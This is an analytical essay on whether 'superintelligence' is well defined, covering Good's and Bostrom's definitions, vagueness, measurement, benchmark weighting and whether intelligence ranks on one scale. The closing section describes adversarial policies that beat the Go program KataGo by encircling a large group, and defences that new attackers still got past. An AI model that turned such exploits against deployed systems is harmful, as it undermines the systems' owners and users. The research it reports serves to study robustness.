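# Is "superintelligence" a well-defined idea? Human limits and the meaning, measurement and goals of superhuman AI

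## What it means for "superintelligence" to be well defined

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Bostrom offered the definition only "tentatively", in a passage reproduced in *AI as IA* (2025). If people cannot follow how such an intellect thinks, or judge everything it produces, it is unclear how they can know what they mean by the word.

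In everyday discussion, the puzzle becomes whether people can perceive something so far above them well enough to specify it. In *Superintelligence*, a short history of the word, Nerlich (2024) suggests that superintelligence is possibly "not something you recognise but something you believe in". In *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, Kornetzke (2026) expects such a system to have strategies that people are "probably incapable of imagining". Madgula (2026) objects in *Is 'Superintelligence' Really Coming For Us* that nobody has a technical definition precise enough to determine when superintelligence arrives.

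Madgula's complaint concerns the definition, Nerlich's concerns detection, and Kornetzke's concerns understanding. A sharper definition would answer Madgula's complaint but not Kornetzke's. Kornetzke says nobody can imagine the strategies in question, yet the remark is intelligible, so a person can apparently understand a description without being able to picture everything that fits it.

### The origin of the term

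Nerlich, using the Oxford English Dictionary, traced the word "superintelligence" to an 1822 reference to "divine superintelligence", and found that the plainer sense of greater than normal intelligence was established around 1876. The idea of a machine that outdoes people intellectually is more recent. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's expectation in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

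The statistician I. J. Good turned this expectation into a definition. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) first imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then at greater cost one with that of a baby, and with a little more money "the baby Newton and better". They would then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good inferred that such a machine could design even better machines.

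Good's definition works purely by comparison. It does not describe how the machine thinks, and Good did not claim to know how the machines that would follow it would think. In the paper's abstract he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He evidently thought he could define a class of machines without knowing how they work.

Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quoted Good's definition and made superhuman intellect the essence of the "singularity", a point beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used the current term and, like Good, defined it by comparison with humans. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and left open what it is made of and whether it is conscious.

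Later usage is looser. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that writers often use "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably, but it defines "ultraintelligence" to include the capacity for self-improvement. Good instead inferred self-improvement from his definition. The difference matters because a machine could surpass people at every intellectual task while its owners kept it from redesigning itself. Such a machine would still be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

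### What the comparison compares

A comparative definition needs some idea of what the systems have more or less of. AI research usually starts from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, and an environment can be any situation, task or problem. Legg and Hutter based this description on what existing definitions have in common. Nearly all tie intelligence to success at something, and most assume that the agent does not fully know its surroundings in advance and has to learn.

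Not everyone accepts the formula. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses it alongside a definition by the AI researcher Pei Wang, who describes intelligence as the capacity to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. A machine that succeeded everywhere through unlimited computing power would do very well by Legg and Hutter's standard but would not be intelligent in Wang's sense. Still, "achieving goals in many environments" is good enough as a working idea. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that an abacus or a hand calculator outpaces people at arithmetic without being more intelligent than they are. The breadth of the working idea explains why, since a calculator pursues only one kind of goal in one kind of environment.

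A domain is a group of tasks, such as mathematics or negotiation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use as a sample of a domain. The reference group is the set of humans with whom they compare the system: a median person, the best expert, a large organisation or all of humanity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as a human across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the median human as its reference group for AGI, and begins its account of superintelligence with two questions: on what tasks, and compared to which humans, is a system "super"? Without answers, "superintelligence" is incomplete, just as "tall" is incomplete until we know whether it describes a child or a basketball player.

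### Five demands on a definition

A critic who calls a term ill defined may be asking for any of five things:

- clear cases and clear non-cases, so that competent speakers agree on some things to which the term applies and some to which it does not;
- a sharp boundary, so that everything falls on one side or the other;
- a single ordering, so that of any two things one has more of the quality, or both have it equally;
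- an operational test, meaning a procedure that people can carry out to decide whether the term applies;
- content that people can grasp, so that speakers understand what they are ascribing and are not just repeating a label.

Useful terms routinely fail some of these. "Tall" has clear cases, content that any child can grasp, and an undisputed ordering, but it lacks a sharp boundary. Philosophers call such terms vague because they have borderline cases, such as a man of 180 cm. Knowing his height to the millimetre would not settle whether he is tall, so vagueness is a different defect from being hard to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes absolute borderline cases, in which the question itself is incomplete and no analysis or inquiry can complete it. A minority of philosophers, the epistemicists, hold that "tall" does have an exact cut-off, fixed by how speakers use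 the word, but that nobody can discover where it is. Even if they are right, an undiscoverable cut-off does not help anyone decide whom to call tall.

The oldest argument about vagueness, the sorites paradox or paradox of the heap, shows that a blurred boundary presupposes an ordering. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so apparently a million grains are not a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that such an argument needs a series of items ordered along the dimension that decides whether the word applies, with neighbours that barely differ. For "superintelligent", the series could be successive versions of one AI system, each slightly better than the last at everything. Nobody could name the version at which superintelligence began, but objecting to the missing threshold means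 accepting that the versions are ordered.

That concession matters a lot for "intelligent" in general. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the word as an example of vagueness in several dimensions, because it leaves open which qualities matter and how to combine them into one measure. Two people can agree on every test result of two systems and still disagree about which is more intelligent. This is a worse problem for superintelligence than the blurred threshold, because "exceeds" has no settled meaning when there is no settled way to rank the systems. The exception is a system that is ahead in every domain, since it ranks higher however the domains are weighted.

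A blurred threshold alone does not stop a term from being informative. The same encyclopedia models "tall" with a threshold that varies between speakers along a bell curve, centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 190 cm then counts as tall for about 98% of thresholds, a man of 180 cm for half, and a man of 170 cm for about 2%. A listener who hears that Safia is tall cannot work out her exact height, but can reasonably give more weight to greater heights. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive by some date can inform people in the same way. Madgula is right that the definition does not fix the day of arrival, but the forecast could still turn out clearly true or clearly false.

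### Temperature and life

Temperature is a quantity, so the question of where to draw a boundary arises only for a class such as "hot". Temperature has an ordering and excellent tests, but scientists had to work for both. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, compares three thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. An operationalist would say that each liquid defines its own temperature, while a realist would say that at most one of them is correct and would then have to explain how to find out which. Even the fixed points took effort to establish. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* recounts that the Royal Society had to appoint a committee in 1776 to bring order to thermometry.

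Measuring temperatures too high for ordinary thermometers was a problem more like that of measuring superhuman ability. The potter Josiah Wedgwood estimated the heat of kilns from how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics proposed other methods. According to the NYU notes, Chang judged that each rival standard was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another. Agreement among independent methods is weaker evidence than a direct check, but it was enough of a basis for further work.

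A good scale doesn't support every claim people make with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Similarly, an ordering of minds is not enough to give meaning to the claim that a machine is "ten times smarter than a human".

"Life" is less well defined on most counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* reports perhaps thousands of competing definitions and no sign of consensus, though most researchers agree that living and non-living things differ. NASA's working definition, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", may include viruses and exclude mules, which are sterile. The entry distinguishes theoretical definitions, which a single counterexample can refute, from operational ones, which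 narrow down a field of inquiry and can be useful even if they misclassify a few cases. Biologists have long managed without a theoretical definition of life. The need for one is more pressing where familiar examples run out, as in the search for life on other planets, and any example of superintelligence would be unfamiliar.

Researchers have begun to propose operational definitions here too. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sorts tasks into families and compares a system with teams of human experts, or with the best existing automated systems, under the same conditions. For each family the test takes the system's average score $q_A$, subtracts the comparison group's average $q_H$, and divides by the standard error of the difference:

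$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

The system passes a family when $m$ reaches a set value, for example 2. Superintelligence requires a pass in every family, along with accelerating self-improvement and near-maximal scores for coordination and physical embodiment. People could run this test, but it may not measure superintelligence. The standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and so does the lead required to pass. If the threshold is 2 and the differences on single tasks have a standard deviation of 10 points, the system needs a lead of 4 points in a family of 25 tasks but only 0.2 points in a family of 10,000. A lead of 0.2 points may be statistically secure, but it is hardly what Bostrom meant by "greatly exceeds". The result also depends on which families the testers include.

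### Three limits in "human perception"

The doubt about human perception conflates limits on what people can sense, conceive and evaluate. Limits on sensing are the easiest to get around. People can't see infrared light, but instruments turn it into pictures and numbers, and physicists can define it. People already infer intelligence from what an agent does rather than seeing it directly.

A limit on what people can conceive would be more fundamental. Some philosophers argue that the way a mind is built may prevent it from forming the concepts that certain truths require, a condition they call cognitive closure. If this is true of people, they could never understand some of what a superintelligence knew. They might therefore not be able to fully grasp what "superintelligence" means. The term could still have clear cases, and minds could still be ranked by intelligence, because neither depends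 on what people can conceive.

People can often evaluate work they would not have produced, meaning they can tell whether it is correct or good. In 1962, Good gave the example of a computer program that had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. For a triangle with apex O and base corners A and B, the program compared triangle AOB with triangle BOA, the same triangle read in the opposite direction. OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle at O is common to both, so the triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal. Good thought some of these machine proofs were better than any the programmers would have come up with, yet a schoolchild can check this one in a minute.

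Checking gets harder when the reasoning is opaque. Good also remarked that people tend to say a machine has made a "judgement" when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. In chess, anyone who knows the rules can still see who won. But Good expected machines to offer political and economic suggestions as well, which have no such clear result and whose effects may take decades to appear. He added, presumably as a joke, that the machines would make an effective deus ex machina if their suggestions were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". It is not clear that people could tell whether the suggestions were sensible.

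## Definitions that compare a system with human beings

A definition that compares a machine with people has to specify the tasks, the reference group, how much better the machine must be, the tools allowed and the time allowed. Most published definitions specify only one or two of these five points.

### From Good to the "Levels of AGI"

Good compared the machine with "any man however clever", meaning any individual, including the cleverest. A machine could therefore meet his definition even if a well-run team still outperformed it. He did not specify how far ahead the machine must be to "far surpass" the clever man, or whether the man may use a library and a computer.

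Bostrom was more explicit about breadth in 1998, when he named "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills" among the fields in which a superintelligence must excel. His definition excludes a machine that excels at mathematics but has very poor social skills. It also requires wisdom, for which there is no agreed test. Unlike Good, Bostrom allowed exceptions by writing "practically every field", but did not say how many.

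Bostrom's 2014 book uses the now standard wording, "virtually all domains of interest", without specifying whose interest counts. It also uses a second wording, "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", which Wilks (2019) quoted in a lecture at Gresham College, adding that Bostrom concedes it is vague. The two wordings don't cover quite the same systems. A machine far ahead in science, engineering and strategy but poor at comforting the bereaved might beat the best minds in "many" domains but not in virtually all of them.

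Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, used percentiles instead of adverbs to compare AI systems with people. Their "Levels of AGI" grade a system by how well it performs and how general it is. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. Their table, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), lists the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. It labels the general version of the same level "Artificial Superintelligence" and gives no examples of it.

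A percentile shows a system's rank but not the size of its lead. A system outperforms 100% of humans at mathematics whether it narrowly beats the world's best mathematician or beats her by as much as she beats a beginner. Unlike Bostrom's definition, the top level therefore does not require a system to outperform humans "greatly", which makes it easier to test and also easier to satisfy.

Some critics think that comparison with humans is an unsound basis for a definition. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls the comparator "human" ill-defined, because people differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and because nobody has specified what resources they may use. According to Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, people differ so much at any given kind of cognitive work that there is no "human level". This variation is a serious problem for definitions of AGI,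 which have to pick out a typical person. It is less of a problem for definitions of superintelligence, because a system that outperforms the best person in a field outperforms everyone else too. The objection about resources still applies, because the best person can do much more with a year and a laptop than with an hour and a pencil.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that when a definition leaves the reference group and the set of tasks unspecified, someone who claims success can quietly choose a favourable group, then add or remove tasks after the fact. It adds that performance definitions usually do not specify how autonomous the system must be, so it is unclear whether a result counts if a skilled operator had to coax it out of the system. Dropping the human comparison is difficult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*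 (2026) objects to human baselines, yet its own target is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do.

### Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology

*From AGI to ASI*, by Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, specifies most of the terms of the comparison between artificial superintelligence (ASI) and human beings. It requires a system to outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The standard for a collective is the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from all of humanity could hypothetically achieve, whether the members combine their work or leave the task to the most capable among them.

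They imagine tens of thousands of experts, roughly the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010. A superintelligence should reliably outperform such groups and finish sooner, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. For a group of 20,000, the machine would have about one year to outperform 200,000 person-years of human work.

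| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks | Margin | Tools | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | any individual, however clever | all intellectual activities | "far" | open | open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | practically every field | "much smarter" | open | open |
| Bostrom, 2014 | humans, or "the best current human minds" | virtually all domains of interest, or "many" | "greatly" | open | open |
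| Morris and colleagues, top level | all humans | general cognitive tasks | any lead | open | open |
| *From AGI to ASI* | tens of thousands of coordinated experts | virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | reliable lead | those of 2010 | ten years for the experts, about one for the system |

The definition specifies 2010 technology because what people can do changes over time. Textbooks, computers and better schooling all make people more capable, and AI systems are tools too. If people could use any technology they could invent, they could build a superintelligence and have it do the task, so no machine could ever exceed them. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years and 2010 technology would not be enough to build one. The exact year is a convention, and a slightly earlier or later one would have worked as well. Fixing a year also means that a system does not stop being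 a superintelligence merely because people acquire better tools.

They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, which doesn't require specifying a date or number of people. Under it, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They set this definition aside for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities far into the superintelligent range. Second, it could be misunderstood to mean that people would no longer be needed. Even if they could add no cognitive work, somebody would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

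The definition they kept is fairly clear about what a superintelligence would have to do, but nobody can carry out the comparison. No one is going to assign 20,000 experts to one problem for a decade, and the experts could not forget what they have learned since 2010. Past results are only weak substitutes. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-generated, computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. A machine succeeded there where the researchers who had worked on the problem had not, but those researchers were presumably few, and a large, coordinated group might have found a proof too.

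### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three ways a system can be ahead of people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

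The differences show up even in a small task like finding a fact on the internet. According to the summary, a person who works at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Collectives do best on work that can be divided into parts. It is not obvious what a tenfold increase in quality would mean.

People disagree about how much a collective gains from size. In the discussion below the summary, one commenter argued that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing, because the scientific community cannot absorb most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Neither side had decisive evidence, but the dispute matters for the DeepMind definition, which assumes that the experts are well coordinated. If poor organisation holds science back, an ideally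 coordinated field would achieve far more than any real one, and a system would have to far outperform real research fields to count as superintelligent.

Bostrom also distinguished what a system can do directly from what it can do indirectly. The three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but each could eventually create the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. A definition should not count indirect reach without a time limit, because if people can eventually build a superintelligence, they already have its indirect reach. The same problem led Genewein and colleagues to fix a date.

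Quality superintelligence fits the standard definition imperfectly. According to the summary, such a mind need not be better or faster than people at the things people can do. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, requires it to be at least as fast as a typical human mind, but a mind could meet that requirement without being better at human work. A mind that could solve problems beyond any human, but was only average at law, teaching and engineering, would not exceed human performance in virtually all domains, as the standard definition requires. Bostrom presumably meant a mind that also outperforms people in most of these fields.

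### Three hard cases

An ordinary human mind run a million times faster would fit Pablo's definition of speed superintelligence in *Speed superintelligence*, which requires only that a system do what "a typical human mind" can do, but much faster. This mind would do no better than before on an untimed exam, but it would get a year's worth of thinking time every 32 seconds. In about ten weeks, it would have as much thinking time as 20,000 experts have in ten years. Whether it could match them depends on how far an average person could get with unlimited time to study, which nobody knows.

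Extra thinking time also helps more in some domains than in others. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, reports the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thought would not speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon hold it back. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on, for example, living organisms or economies have to run in real time if nobody can simulate them precisely enough. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a human could far surpass mathematicians and still have to wait five years for the results of a five-year drug trial. Good's definition and both of Bostrom's do not mention time, so they do not settle whether this mind qualifies.

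In 1998 Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, even though a large corporation can design an airliner and no individual can. He argued that they are not intellects, and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the second reason with a theft of chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee may try to stop the thief, but will act no faster or more cleverly than any other person would. The organisation as a whole contributes only what it worked out months or years before, such as procedures and incentives.

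The claim that a company is not an intellect is harder to assess, because Bostrom's definition allows "an ensemble of networked computers", and Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. It is unclear why a million copies of a program can form one intellect when 100,000 employees cannot. Perhaps it is because copies can share memories and lessons far faster than people can talk, but that is a difference of degree. Genewein and colleagues avoid the question by requiring a superintelligence to outperform large organisations, which rules out existing corporations whether or not they are intellects.

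The last case is a system that equals the best expert in every field but beats none of them. A table in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), quoted earlier, classifies a system that works autonomously "at or beyond expert level" on roughly all intellectual tasks as full AGI, and lists "super-human" general-purpose AI as a related term. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level but not above it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between AGI and ASI as they define it.

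Whether a system surpasses humans can depend on whether it is compared with the best human in each field or with each person across all fields. Suppose the best chemist scores 100 in chemistry and 40 in law, the best lawyer scores 40 in chemistry and 100 in law, and the system scores 100 in both. The system only ties the best human in each field, but it is ahead of each person overall because it matches them in their own field and beats them in the other. Good's phrase "any man however clever" fits either comparison, although his "far surpass" suggests that he wanted a lead in each activity. A system that only ties the best humans in separate fields might well beat the chemist and the lawyer working together on a problem that requires both kinds of knowledge, such as a patent dispute over a new catalyst.

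### Tasks with a ceiling

In noughts and crosses, perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, and a competent adult can learn never to lose. No system can greatly exceed that adult at the game. More generally, if the best possible score on a task is $c$ and the best human score is $h$, a system can beat the best human by at most $c - h$. When people score at or near the best possible score, no system can meet the "greatly exceeds" requirement on that task.

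A definition that requires a system to outperform humans at everything has a problem when humans already do some tasks perfectly. Przemyslaw Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* requires a statistically significant lead in every family of tasks. If humans and the system both did every task in one family perfectly, the difference between their scores and its standard error would both be zero, so the required ratio would be $0/0$ and that family alone would prevent any system from qualifying.

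Chojecki has a method that helps when scores are near the ceiling, although he uses it to measure a system's own improvement. He takes a score $s$ between 0 and 1 and measures the shortfall, $1 - s$, on a logarithmic scale. If experts get 98% of diagnoses right and a system gets 99.9%, the system leads by only 1.9 percentage points but makes one twentieth as many errors, which patients would surely regard as a great improvement. The method doesn't help with noughts and crosses, where a competent player already makes no errors.

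A weaker comparison still works for tasks that people already perform as well as possible. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) calls an artificial general intelligence superhuman if it outperforms a representative human player in at least one game, never does worse in any, and never plays a strategy that human experts judge below average. A system can therefore draw with people at noughts and crosses and still qualify. But so could a system that was slightly better than people at draughts and tied with them at everything else, which is far from what Bostrom meant. The "human obsolescence" definition has a similar weakness for tasks with a performance ceiling. People add nothing to a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly, yet the program is no better at the game than they are.

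Missing information can also impose a ceiling. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski discuss prediction problems that do not get easier with more data of the same kind. One of their examples is American election polling in May 2024, with a response rate below 1.4% and 54.4% of respondents supporting Donald Trump. If $r$ is the response rate, $p$ the support among respondents and $u$ the unknown support among everyone else, then support in the whole population is

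$$rp + (1 - r)u.$$

Because $u$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the poll shows only that Trump's support was between 0.7% and 99.4%. Polling ten times as many people at the same response rate would not narrow this range. Pollsters get a single figure by adjusting for characteristics such as age and then assuming that people who do not respond resemble those who do. A more cautious analyst might assume only that support in the two groups differs by at most 5 percentage points. The range would then be about 49.5% to 59.3%, so Trump might or might not have had a majority.

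The argument so far is arithmetic, and it applies to machines as much as to people. Dominitz and Manski also predict that current machine-learning systems will not do better than humans at finding credible assumptions about missing data. Their evidence is that published work in machine learning mostly fills gaps by assuming that the missing data resemble the rest. This is a fair criticism of common methods, but it is weaker evidence about what a capable system would do if given the same survey as a team of statisticians. Dominitz and Manski concede that AI may someday find an approach that no human can currently imagine.

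The ceiling holds only while the data are fixed. A system that was free to look for other evidence could propose follow-up interviews with people who had not responded, and knowing what to look for is an intellectual skill. People also don't always reach the ceiling. Dominitz and Manski complain that pollsters report single figures with "incredible certitude", so a forecaster who gave an honest range would do better. But no person or system can fill every gap in the data. For example, no one can observe how a patient who received one treatment would have fared on another.

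How badly this affects "virtually all domains" depends on how finely one divides them. No system can greatly exceed people at noughts and crosses, but there is plenty of room to do so in the broader domain of board games, which includes Go. If human activity is divided finely enough, it contains a vast number of trivial tasks that people already do as well as possible, so no possible system would be superintelligent. The words "of interest" presumably exclude most of these tasks, but they don't exclude forecasting elections, which interests people a great deal.

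Bostrom's definition can be changed slightly to fit what he seems to have intended. Under the revised definition, a superintelligence does at least as well as the best humans in virtually all domains, and greatly exceeds them wherever much better performance is possible. Applying it requires knowing where much better performance is possible, and people often find that out only when somebody does better. Chess players could not be sure how much better than the champions anyone could play until programs began to beat them. Nobody yet knows how much better than the best humans it is possible to be at persuasion or political judgement.

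## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

Even with that change, Bostrom's definition compares a system with people one domain at a time. When a system is ahead in some domains and behind in others, judging whether it is more intelligent overall requires combining the results. Several critics deny that there is a correct way to do this, and one concludes that "smarter than humans" means nothing.

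### The argument against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) begin with a definition close to Legg and Hutter's, in which intelligence is more general the wider the range of goals and environments it can handle. There are many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. A self-driving car and a chess program, for example, cannot do each other's tasks. Nobody has a definitive list of goals and environments, or a definitive way to weight them. One reasonable formula might score a system's intelligence at 3.56, while another that is about as plausible gives a very different score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that any single scale of intelligence is arbitrary.

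Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one underlying capacity, used in many tasks, that someone could call intelligence instead of accepting their definition. Working out where objects are in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it has no obvious connection with solving verbal puzzles. A definition that left vision out would ignore a large part of what human minds do. It is hard to dispute that someone can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that no list of abilities or set of weights for them is the right one.

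A small example shows how much the list matters. Suppose a person scores 50 in each of three domains, and a system scores 90, 90 and 20. With equal weights, the system is ahead by 66.7 to 50. Now suppose someone decides that the third domain, say practical work with objects, is really four domains, and the system scores 20 in each. With six domains the system's average falls to 43.3, while the person's stays at 50. The system is now behind, although its abilities are the same as before. If $w$ is the share of the total weight that falls on practical work, the system's average is

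$$90(1 - w) + 20w = 90 - 70w,$$

which is above 50 only when $w$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. The first list gives practical work a third of the weight, and the second gives it two thirds.

Benchmark designers face this choice. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise other tests for choosing domains by their share of the economy. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers the domains where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. They also published a second ranking, which drops three domains where safety filters sometimes block a model's answers and gives partial credit for incomplete work. They think one could argue that either ranking is the correct one. OpenAI's models lead both, so changing the domains does not always change the winner.

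In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his site The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly went further and called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He argued that if intelligence were a single dimension, we should be able to rank a parrot, an octopus, a horse and a gorilla correctly, and that there is no evidence of such an order. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things.

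In *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, de Villiers-Botha also uses animals to argue that intelligence has many dimensions. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different abilities, each suited to the animal's own goals. More intelligence might even harm an animal, if it uses more energy or supplies more information than the animal can sort through. That possibility bears on whether extra intelligence is useful, not on whether it can be ranked, because a harmful ability is still an ability. The animal examples show that many pairs of minds have no clear order, but Kelly's conclusion also requires that no mind could be clearly ahead of ours. De Villiers-Botha accepts that a mind could in principle be superior along every dimension, but doubts that anyone knows how to build one or that it would be much use in the near future.

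### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and their colleagues go further and deny that human intelligence is general at all. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that people are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival and do not notice how many other tasks they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he plays badly compared with programs that are not particularly hard to write.

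Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that the brain is general in a different sense, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and his colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis is describing a brain without those limits. Any comparison of actual minds has to include the limits, so his point does not provide a scale for ranking them.

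Goldfeder and his colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as an alternative to AGI. Such a system could learn to exceed people at every human task, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks, so testers would not need an ever-growing checklist of skills.

The weighting problem remains when we measure speed of learning. Suppose one system learns a new board game in an hour and a new language in a month, while another takes a day for the game and a week for the language. Which one adapts faster overall depends on how much weight we give to games and languages. The proposal also limits tasks outside the human range to those with "utility". Its proponents don't define that term and consider the choice of definition largely irrelevant to their argument, but without one, nobody can tell which tasks the system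 has to be able to learn.

### When one system is better at everything

The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing centre field in baseball requires several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Felten pointed out that all major-league centre fielders are far better at the position than he is, because they are far better at every one of those skills. In the same way, one mind can be more intelligent than another by being better in every dimension.

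A system dominates a person if it does at least as well in every domain and better in at least one. Let $s_i$ be the system's score in domain $i$, $h_i$ the person's score, and $w_i$ the weight of the domain. If the system dominates and every weight is positive, then

$$\sum_i w_i s_i > \sum_i w_i h_i.$$

If one system scores at least as high as another on every ability, and higher on at least one, its weighted total is higher whatever positive weights are used. People who disagree about the weights must therefore agree on which system is ahead. A system that dominated every human in this way would rank above every human under any such weighting, even if nobody could rank an octopus against a horse. Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless is therefore wrong.

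A reader commenting on Felten's post reasonably objected that, although the component skills of baseball are well known, it is less clear that anyone has a complete list of the components of intelligence. A system can outperform people in every listed domain and still be behind in one that the list omits. A long and varied list makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

A system does not dominate a person if the person is ahead in even one domain, and anyone who gives nearly all the weight to that domain will rank the person first. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" therefore covers some systems that do not dominate. If a system leads by 40 points in 99 domains and trails by 30 points in one other, it is ahead by an average of 39.3 points with equal weights. The last domain would need more than 57% of the total weight to put the person ahead, and hardly anyone would give that much to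 a domain such as folding laundry. Chilson and Schwitzgebel may be right that no weighting is uniquely correct, but that does not make every comparison arbitrary, because all the weightings that anyone would seriously propose could still agree.

Applying the phrase "virtually all" still requires counting domains. A critic could divide laundry into 200 domains, one for each kind of garment. The system would then lead in only 99 of 299, about a third, and with equal weights it would be 6.8 points behind on average. Most people would sensibly reply that folding socks and folding shirts are not separate domains of human thought, but that is a judgement about what matters, which no measurement could establish. The definition is therefore clear for a system that dominates people and fairly clear for one with a few minor exceptions, but not for one with major weaknesses, because people can reasonably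 disagree about how much those weaknesses count.

### Exceptions inside a domain

Dividing a domain more finely can also reveal weaknesses that an average hides. In Go, for example, programs such as KataGo could easily beat the best human players by 2022. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to defeat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games. Its best-known method was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect. The amateur Kellin Pelrine learned the method and, in early 2023, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

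The attacking program beat KataGo but was not good at Go in general, and a novice among the researchers beat it easily. KataGo would have easily beaten that novice in any ordinary game, so the three players cannot be ranked on one scale, even at Go alone. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), a follow-up by Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested three defences, including training on positions like the ones KataGo had lost. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers got past all three.

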